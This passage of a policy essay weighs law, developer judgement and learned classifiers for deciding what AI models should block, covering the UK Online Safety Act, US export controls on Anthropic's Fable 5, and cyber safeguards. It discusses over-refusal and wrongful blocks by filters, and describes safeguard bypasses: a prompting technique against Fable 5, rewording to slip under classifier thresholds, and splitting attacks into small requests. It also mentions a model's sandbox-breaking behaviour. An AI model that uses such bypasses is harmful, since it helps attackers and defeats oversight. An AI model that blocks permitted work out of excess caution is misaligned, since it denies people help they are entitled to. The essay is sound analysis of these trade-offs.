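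The law can also hinder good filters, as with the US ban on testing safeguards with simulated CSAM. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM. Companies cannot exempt themselves from criminal law, which is a strong argument for involving lawmakers.

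### Who has to look for it

People who agree on what is illegal still disagree about how hard services should search for it. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 that protection has covered messaging apps and web-based email. Without an exception, a provider that scans private messages for known abuse images may be breaking the law. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception that allowed scanning but did not require it, and later extended the exception to 3 April 2026.

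In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics called "chat control", that would have let authorities order a service to scan messages for CSAM, even encrypted ones. The European Parliament wanted to limit such orders to suspects and to exempt encrypted messages. In November 2025 national governments settled on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and would make permanent the temporary exception that allows voluntary scanning. The EU's institutions agreed that CSAM should be illegal but spent more than three years disagreeing about whose messages could be scanned. Whenever the temporary exception lapses, companies that want to keep scanning lose their clearest legal basis for doing so.

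Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a service to use detection technology, but only technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026), ministers had not approved those standards by February 2026, so Ofcom had issued no orders. This process is slow, but a government ought to decide how many mistakes it will tolerate before it compels scanning.

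Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, disagrees with the regulator, Ofcom, about what the Act requires. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he argued that platforms must look for illegal content proactively, and complained that Ofcom had told the committee they need not. Later that month, Ofcom announced stricter rules for sites and apps in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

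Since 7 April 2026, services have had a separate duty to report the abuse material they detect to the National Crime Agency, as Ofcom reminded them in its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). This makes a classifier's mistake more serious for the parent who photographs a child for a doctor, because the mistake can reach the police if no reviewer catches it.

### Lawful material that children should not see

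American law on restricting minors' access to material that adults may lawfully see starts from *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). Sam Ginsberg sold two "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because a state may define obscenity differently for minors. It held that parents are entitled to laws that support them, and that the state has its own interest in children's wellbeing. Parents could still buy the magazines for their children. The Court did not require proof that the magazines did any harm, only that the legislature's belief that they did was not irrational.

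A website can't see its customers as Ginsberg could, so an online version of the rule also burdens adults, who have to prove their age. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The six-justice majority held that adults have no right to access such material without an age check, so the burden on their speech was only incidental. Texas therefore had to show only that the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

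The three dissenters wanted a stricter test that would have required Texas to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The Court had applied that test in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), where it pointed to parental filters as a possible alternative.

American legislatures have much less freedom outside sexual material. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The British Parliament faces no such limit, and the *Online Safety Act 2023* goes much further. It defines harm as "physical or psychological harm", including harm that people do to themselves or others because of what they saw. The definition avoids the philosophers' dispute because it names kinds of injury but no baseline for measuring them.

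The Act then sorts content that is harmful to children into three groups. Lazarus (2026) set out the corresponding duties in a presentation.

| Group | Content | Duty of services that children are likely to use |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography, and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Prevent all children from encountering it |
| Priority | Violence, hate and abuse, bullying, harmful substances, dangerous stunts | Protect children in age groups at risk |
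| Non-designated | Anything else that passes the residual test | Protect children in age groups at risk |

The residual test covers content that carries "a material risk of significant harm" to "an appreciable number" of children in the UK. Parliament did not say how many children count as "appreciable", but it excluded some risks that other laws cover, such as financial loss and unsafe products.

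The wording of the self-harm category matters for the 15-year-old who asks how people recover. It covers content that encourages or promotes self-harm or gives instructions for it, so neither the question nor a sensible answer falls inside it. Ofcom's *Guidance on content harmful to children* exists because the Act requires the regulator to publish examples of what it does and does not consider harmful. (As passed in 2023, the duties apply to search engines and to services where users share content, so they reach a chatbot only if it does one of those things.)

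The draft bill also contained duties on "legal but harmful" content for adults. It would have required the largest platforms to say in their terms how they would treat such content, though they could have left it up. Critics expected companies facing fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue to delete it anyway, so that adults would lose access to speech Parliament had never been willing to ban. The government dropped these duties in November 2022 and instead required the biggest platforms to apply their own terms consistently and give adults tools to avoid some kinds of content. It kept the duties for children, for whom even Mill allowed more protection.

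Ofcom must review the children's categories at least every three years and advise on changes. In February 2026 it asked for evidence of how often children encounter harmful content, what physical or psychological harm follows, and whether Parliament's list should change. That October it published its first review, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), the share of children who encountered harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months that the duties were in force. Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. Children commonly encountered several kinds of harmful content through personalised feeds.

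This is disappointing for supporters of the Act, but weak evidence that the law has failed. The measure counts children who saw any harmful content, so it would not show a fall in how often each child saw it. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government first set out its plans, told the Lords committee that harms multiply, so a lack of improvement may not mean failure. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the Act's approach, said enforcement was only just beginning, though both she and Wright admitted to some bias.

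Ofcom recommended moving body stigma content and depression content, both of which it had already counted as non-designated content, into the priority group. Ofcom can only advise, so the change depends on the government.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Computer crime law draws a less usable boundary than CSAM law does, because most of it depends on permission and intent. In Britain, for instance, supplying a hacking tool is a crime if the supplier intends or expects someone to use it for an offence. A supplier without that intent or expectation can lawfully provide the same code, so the law gives a filter little basis for deciding what to block.

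In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use an AI model. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy filtering. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

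On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

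Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken seriously the requests to fix the bypass, which officials believed had opened up the stronger model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

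Anthropic's tests, by contrast, suggested that the bypass gave attackers almost no additional help. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

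The government could still have made a better argument than one based on the vulnerabilities themselves. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from using its most dangerous abilities, and outsiders had bypassed some of those safeguards within three days. Officials could not know that afternoon whether the next bypass would be equally minor. That uncertainty might justify a short pause to check, but it is harder to see how it justified more than two weeks of restrictions on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

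On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier it had trained in close collaboration with the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The safety margin was already unusually large before this change.

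When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. So the change probably did little to stop attackers from finding those flaws, and it burdened programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute, perhaps including the engineer testing her own product.

Much of the criticism concerned the order's legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found it novel that Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology and remote access to the model as an export. Companies had long relied on three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.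 A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The decision also went through little formal process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had warned in June that such letters leave industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat.

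### Vague terms, growing lists and private pressure

Critics of government control expect vague laws to make companies block too much. James Baker of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, quoted Ofcom's definition of depression content as content that "glamourises glorifies or romanticises" depression, hopelessness or despair. Baker (2026) illustrated his post with *The Death of Chatterton*, a Victorian painting of a young poet's suicide, with a mock Ofcom notice across it. He wrongly called the proposal a new "priority offence", since posting such content would not be a crime. But a classifier would have to distinguish romanticised despair from a sad song or a teenager describing how she feels. Body stigma is no easier to classify. Ofcom consulted experts in 2024, and its *Note from expert roundtable on 'Body image content'* recorded that the wider category of body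 image content was "challenging to define" and likely to include some fitness content.

Incentives make vagueness worse. In the blocking rule p > C / (C + H), H is the harm of a miss and C is the cost of a wrongful refusal. A law that fines companies for misses raises H for the company. Unless the law also penalises wrongful refusals, C stays the same, and the company's best threshold falls below the one that would be best for the public.

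Companies do not always respond with too much caution, though. None of the services covered by an Ofcom review rated itself "high" risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content in its risk assessment under the Act, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. Ofcom thought that some had given weak reasons for low ratings. A vague duty can evidently lead companies to understate risks in their assessments as well as to block too much content.

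Supporters of legislation can answer that lawmakers are able to raise C too, by requiring reasons and appeals and by penalising careless removal. Lawmakers can also write narrower definitions, but Wright told the Lords committee that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is finished, which is why the government built the Act around a general duty of care. The Act's combination of named categories and a residual test seems a reasonable compromise for children's feeds, but it would be a poor one for exploit code, where a term such as "dangerous cyber capability" could cover much of a security engineer's routine work.

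Another objection is that lists grow. In December 2025 the British government added two crimes, encouraging serious self-harm and cyberflashing (sending unwanted sexual images), to the Act's list of priority offences, which carry specific duties for services. Ofcom now wants to add two more kinds of content to the children's priority list. Technical systems can also spread to new uses. The internet provider BT built Cleanfeed to block child abuse websites, and in 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use the same technology to block a site that helped people find pirated films.

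Defenders reply that each of these steps happened in public. Ofcom called for evidence and published its advice, and BT argued its case before a judge. By contrast, a company can add a category to its classifier without telling anyone. This is a good reply for written categories, but it is less reassuring about scanning systems, because once a system can read every private message, a later government needs only to change what it looks for.

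The most serious difficulty is pressure that officials apply outside formal law. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It banned nothing, but the distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship. Such cases are hard to bring without clear evidence of the pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who thought officials had pushed platforms to remove their posts lost because they could not show that the officials had caused the removals.

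The export controls began with a formal order, but the government also applied informal pressure. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share new models with the government before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. No official ordered the new classifier's threshold, so a programmer whose debugging request is blocked has no decision to appeal.

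People who favour lawmaking can fairly call this an argument for more law. On the day it received the letter, Anthropic made a similar point in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could let officials suspend a model at once, provided they publish their reasons within days, allow outside experts to examine the evidence, and let the order expire unless a court renews it. It could also require a public record of any filter change the government asks for, so that the people affected have something to challenge. Even then, officials who can suspend a product could get much of what they want by hinting that they might do so.

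## The case for developers setting a cautious boundary

Developers test a new model before releasing it, so they are the first to learn what it can do. After release, they also see what people ask of it. Supporters of developer control think a company with this knowledge should draw the boundary itself, revise it as evidence comes in, and block doubtful requests when allowing a harmful one could be catastrophic.

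In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite that campaign in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* as a reason for closer monitoring. In their method, Claude judges after each answer whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. On Claude Fable 5 this caught 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Developers can therefore miss some misuse at first, but a regulator without access to the conversations could not have run this check.

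Developers can also act quickly. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained and released the classifier that blocks Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. By contrast, Ofcom can wait up to three years between reviews of the content that British law treats as harmful to children.

### The rule behind a safety margin

The argument for blocking doubtful requests builds on the cost rule given earlier. Write C_over for the cost of a wrongful block and C_miss for the cost of a miss. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking is cheaper on average when p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_over, which rearranges to

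p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks | Block above | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one, right at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 99 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 999 |

Any request between the threshold and 50% is probably harmless, and the filter blocks it anyway. That range is the safety margin.

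Nobody knows how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block, and the worst case has a large effect on where a developer should set the boundary. Suppose a developer thinks a miss is probably 9 times as bad as a wrongful block, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it is 909 times as bad. The average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 909 = 99, so the developer should block requests with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though its most likely estimate alone would have put the threshold at 10%. This is a good argument for caution with a new model, whose worst uses nobody has seen yet. It also means that what everyone else is allowed to ask may depend on the developer's guess about a rare disaster, which outsiders can't check.

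The estimate of C_over matters just as much. A defender who gets no help may leave a flaw unfixed, and an attacker may then find it. If one wrongful block in ten led to a break-in as harmful as one allowed by a miss, C_over would be at least a tenth of C_miss, and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

Developers currently supply both estimates, usually in words. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", but it gives no figure. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, a user whose biology question is blocked loses almost nothing, since she would otherwise have had no Fable 5 at all, but she loses a good deal compared with having a more precise filter. In August Anthropic released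 such a filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic did not have that filter at the June launch, so comparing the block with a delay was fair then, but the comparison became less persuasive each week the broad filter stayed in place.

A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker rewords a request so that the classifier's estimated probability of harm falls from 30% to 5%. A filter with a 10% threshold lets the request through, while one with a 1% threshold still blocks it. Anthropic argues that most of the jailbreaks it sees are minor ones like this, which get an attacker into the margin but not to anything dangerous.

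The rule supports caution much less in some parts of child protection. When a 15-year-old asks how people recover from self-harm, a bad answer and a needless refusal could both end in injury. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and there is no reason for a margin. For the parent who photographs a child for a doctor, the threshold depends on the action. Blocking the picture delays medical advice, but reporting the parent may start a police investigation, so where the law allows a choice, a developer should require much stronger evidence before reporting.

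### Anthropic's four categories

After restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the boundary that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to follow.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, moving stolen data | Helps attackers far more than defenders, or could do very great harm | Block everything |
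| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, stealing passwords, finding flaws that other models can't | Professionals do this daily, but only context separates them from criminals | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Mostly defensive | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
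| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, investigating an intrusion, studying how a piece of malware works | Improves security with almost no chance of abuse | Allow; any block is a mistake |

The prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly hide from security software and move data out of a network, for example to test whether their own alarms work, but it blocks requests for help with either because both are so common in real attacks. The engineer's request for an exploit for a flaw in her own product falls into the high-risk category, so the filter is working as intended when it stops her. Loukides's news-gathering tool, by contrast, belongs in the benign category, which includes news about cyber activity.

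The margin mostly affects low-risk requests. Anthropic does not consider these requests very concerning, but it blocks many of them so that fewer high-risk requests get through. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and said it knew this would frustrate users.

The boundary has since moved. In July, the test for finding vulnerabilities was how hard the flaw was for other models to find. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable would search source code for flaws for anyone, but would still refuse to search compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. The reasoning is that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the finished product. The new test is more practical because a classifier can distinguish source code from compiled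 programs. But it offers little protection for open-source software, because attackers can read the code as easily as anyone else.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier stops a cybersecurity request, Fable usually passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing. At launch Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, although the same safeguards may be triggered again if the original request is still in the conversation.

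A fallback reduces both costs in the rule because honest users and attackers still get an answer. C_over shrinks, and C_miss shrinks to the harm Fable would have enabled beyond what Opus does. Suppose a miss was 99 times as costly as a wrongful block, and Opus removes four-fifths of the honest user's loss while giving the attacker almost nothing. The ratio rises to 495, and the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If Opus also gives the attacker four-fifths of what he wanted, the ratio and threshold stay at 99 and 1%.

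Falling back to a weaker model justifies a wider margin only where that model is nearly as good for honest work and much worse for attacks. That may be true of routine debugging, but it is less likely for finding difficult flaws, where the defender loses the same ability as the attacker. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired so consistently in its cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8.

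At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, the figure includes every fallback, even correct ones, so it gives an upper bound on total disruption but doesn't measure how many blocks were mistaken. The rate among security workers could also be much higher. If they accounted for one session in fifty, all of their sessions could trigger a fallback and the average could still be under 5%. On its help page, Anthropic warns people who use Fable 5 or 5.1 for routine cybersecurity tasks to "expect high fallback rates".

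The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. In early testing, it made about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 and about 55% fewer blocks overall. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

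Fable 5.1 had already reduced interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A user who got the full benefit of both updates would now see about 16% of the original number, though the two reductions were measured differently and may not combine this way. If robustness held steady, many of the blocks that disappeared had been stopping harmless work. Developers can reasonably present this as caution that eased as the classifiers improved, but the delay burdened the people who had been blocked since June.

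### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra

OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, before the model's release, reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

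Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers and a weaker model to handle the requests they block. OpenAI uses classifiers too, but for Astra it put more of its new effort into training the model itself to refuse. In a test of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers still have to stop the remaining attempts, about one in twelve.

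OpenAI also refuses a broader range of help to accounts it considers higher risk. This fits the cost rule, because an account's history is evidence about p. But the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI assesses accounts, so a user subject to the stricter boundary could hardly contest the assessment. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* similarly lists "account trust signals" among the things the company uses to reduce wrongful blocks.

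Another set of monitors checks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action. If software is calling the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". This admission is useful because it distinguishes the boundary OpenAI thinks is right from the one it could build in time. Outsiders can also hold the company to its stated intention to cause less friction.

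### Rating the request and ignoring the stated purpose

A list of categories doesn't explain how to weigh a request that helps both sides. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, offer a method for doing so. Most of them work at the security company Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research. They rate each request on five dimensions:

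- offensive action contribution, or how much of an attack the answer would carry out;
- offensive risk, or how much harm that attack could do;
- technical complexity, or how much expertise the answer would supply;
- defensive benefit, or how much the answer could improve somebody's security;
- expected frequency for legitimate users, or how often defenders ask for such a thing.

Security practitioners and AI safety experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, then labelled them on candidate dimensions. The team looked for pairs of requests that seemed alike but plausibly deserved different decisions. It revised the dimensions' definitions until they separated the pairs, and dropped dimensions that didn't help. The result is a structured summary of expert opinion, and the paper does not present it as an objective measurement.

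Four requests about the same private codebase illustrate the first dimension. The first asks the model to scan the code for syntax errors, which gives an attacker nothing useful. The second asks it to scan for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious web security flaws. This helps an attacker a little, but they would still have to exploit any flaws the model found. The third also asks for an exploit for each flaw, so the model does the main technical work. The fourth also asks the model to find targets with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and run the exploits against them, which is close to a complete attack. The last three requests all begin with the same vulnerability scan, so a filter that looked only at the topic might treat them alike.

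Small technical details can also change how risky a request is. Making a program start automatically is common on Windows and fairly easy for antivirus software to detect. Doing the same on a Cisco Meraki network device is rarer, takes more skill and is harder to detect. Three established frameworks for describing attacks put requests for help with these two tasks in the same class, but Linder and colleagues rate the Cisco request as riskier.

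The experts ignored what users said about their purpose, because attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their introductory wording. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them, and delete the activity logs. All three models refused one version and carried out the other. Anthropic found a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

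A filter that ignores users' stated purpose is harder to fool, but it also ignores what distinguishes the engineer from a thief. Linder and colleagues suggest looser rules for users who have verified their identity, which only helps if the verification is reliable.

The framework fits the cost rule fairly well. Its first three dimensions help to estimate C_miss, and defensive benefit helps to estimate C_over. Frequency fits less well, because Linder and colleagues treat a rare request as a weak sign of bad intent, while p depends on how many attackers make the request compared with defenders. If 1,000 defenders and 5 attackers send a request each month, p is about 0.5%, and a filter with a 1% threshold should allow it. With 100 defenders and the same 5 attackers, p is nearly 5%, and the filter should block it. The paper proposes adding the frequency of illegitimate use in future, which would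 supply the attacker numbers needed to calculate p. Estimating that frequency would take real data on misuse, most of which developers hold.

Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless-looking requests can add up to a harmful operation. An attacker can split the work into small tasks that would each score low, as happened in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted. Rating requests one at a time cannot solve this, so developers have begun to look at more of the conversation. Anthropic's self-assessment covers whole conversations, and OpenAI has expanded the context available to its monitors for high-risk users. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This broader monitoring strengthens the case for having developers set the boundary, though keeping the traffic reduces the privacy of business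 customers whose data Anthropic would otherwise not have kept. An attacker who divides the work between two companies' models may still escape notice.

### Who checks the developer

Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block. A user who is wrongly blocked has little recourse. She can press "Send feedback", and Anthropic uses these reports to improve the classifier. If Opus also refuses her request, she can apply for verified access. Neither option gets her a ruling on the request itself, or the independent review available to users of online platforms under EU law.

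A user whose request is wrongly blocked may still be charged for it. Anthropic charges when its classifiers for biology, frontier model development or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) block a request before any answer appears. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in those areas. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, which implies that mistakes are more common there.

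Both companies put more effort into finding misses than wrongful blocks. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks and has announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night, and OpenAI also has a round-the-clock programme. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, this division of effort is sensible. But a company that looks hard for only one kind of mistake will have poor evidence about the other, and the ratio of 99 depends on both.

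Commercial interests can also shape the boundary. Fable 5 launched with limits on helping people build advanced language models, which is Anthropic's own business. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised these limits and quoted Anthropic's explanation that it feared speeding up rival developers who might have weaker safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post, considers the limits legitimate but acknowledges that the motive may be partly competitive. Anthropic had planned to secretly alter requests and steer the model's answers in a narrow set of cases. After an outcry it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, and users now see when they have been moved to Opus. A hidden intervention is much worse than an ordinary block because users who don't know about it can't complain, apply for access or go elsewhere.

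Anthropic has a less obvious conflict of interest in cybersecurity. Any company on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. The safety reason for this is sound, since such a product is harder to use for attacks than a general chat model. But Anthropic is selling some of the help in one product that it withholds in another, so it has less reason to hurry with the filter.

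Competition pushes developers to block less. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. When customers leave, the developer bears some of the harm from wrongful blocks, but it may also be tempted to loosen a filter that was right. Governments also apply pressure, as Anthropic found when export controls preceded its stricter classifier.

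Changes in what the filters block are a nuisance for anyone who builds a routine around a model, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change again. Developers can answer that most of the changes since July have let users do more, and that a statute passed in June might have locked in the worst version. They can also point to an external bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one. US government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the July change and agreed that they were extremely strong.

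All of those tests looked for harmful content that filters missed. Developers could answer the complaint about private judgement better by letting outside reviewers examine a random sample of blocked requests, with users' identities removed, and publish the share that were harmless. Developers could also publish, even as a rough range, how many times worse they considered missing a harmful request than blocking a harmless one when they set each threshold. Security workers could then debate whether stopping one attacker is worth turning away 9 security workers, or 99.

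## The case for learning the boundary from examples and public judgement

One company wrote the four categories that decide what Fable 5 does with a security request, and its staff had to predict which requests people would send. Supporters of a learned boundary doubt that anyone can predict this well enough. Whether a message is harmful depends on its context, and no rulebook can list every context. People are also often better at recognising a harmful case than at defining harm. A developer could therefore train a system to learn the boundary from thousands of cases that people have already judged. If many different people judged the cases, the boundary would depend less on one company's opinions and commercial interests.

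Courts have long combined rules with cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models with judges, who start from a statute and use earlier decisions to work out what it means for the facts in front of them. He cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that people making rules for the future don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. People who write rules for filters have both problems. A company that banned "hacking tools" in 2015 probably wouldn't have foreseen chat models that find flaws in software, or decided whether it wanted them to. A judge who meets a new kind of case can reason from similar ones, and a system trained on decided cases can do something comparable.

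### Training on labelled examples

The oldest method is supervised learning. A developer collects content and pays people, usually three to five per item, to mark each item as safe or unsafe. The majority vote becomes the item's label, and the developer trains a classifier to predict that label for new content.

OpenAI points out that a classifier trained this way is never given the policy that the labellers followed. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. This can work very well, and the finished classifier is fast and cheap to run. But most of the unsafe examples may share a feature by coincidence, such as a technical word, and the filter will then block harmless requests that share it too. Gathering enough examples is also slow, and a developer that changes its policy has to retrain the classifier.

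### Writing a policy and generating the examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from text. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, "explaining high-school chemistry" is on the permitted list and "purifying restricted chemicals" is on the forbidden one. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper describes how the researchers turned such a list into a filter:

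1. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and disguise some with known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of jailbreaking techniques.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless material from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

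In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that worked against the prototype on all ten test questions. But it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, added more kinds of rewording and reset the thresholds. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, although it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The researchers made several changes at once, but they considered the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals. A policy that lists only what to block doesn't show the classifier how far each ban extends.

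Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs in 2026, including a rebuilt version of the older one.

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
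| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

A probe is a simple calculation on the chat model's internal activity. It needs almost no extra computing power because the chat model has already done most of the computation. In the final design, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

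The new design explains little of the drop in the refusal rate. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% must have other causes, such as the choice of threshold. The reduction in computation is much clearer. The final design's jailbreak rate is based on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts, so it is uncertain whether that rate is really lower than those of the two designs above it.

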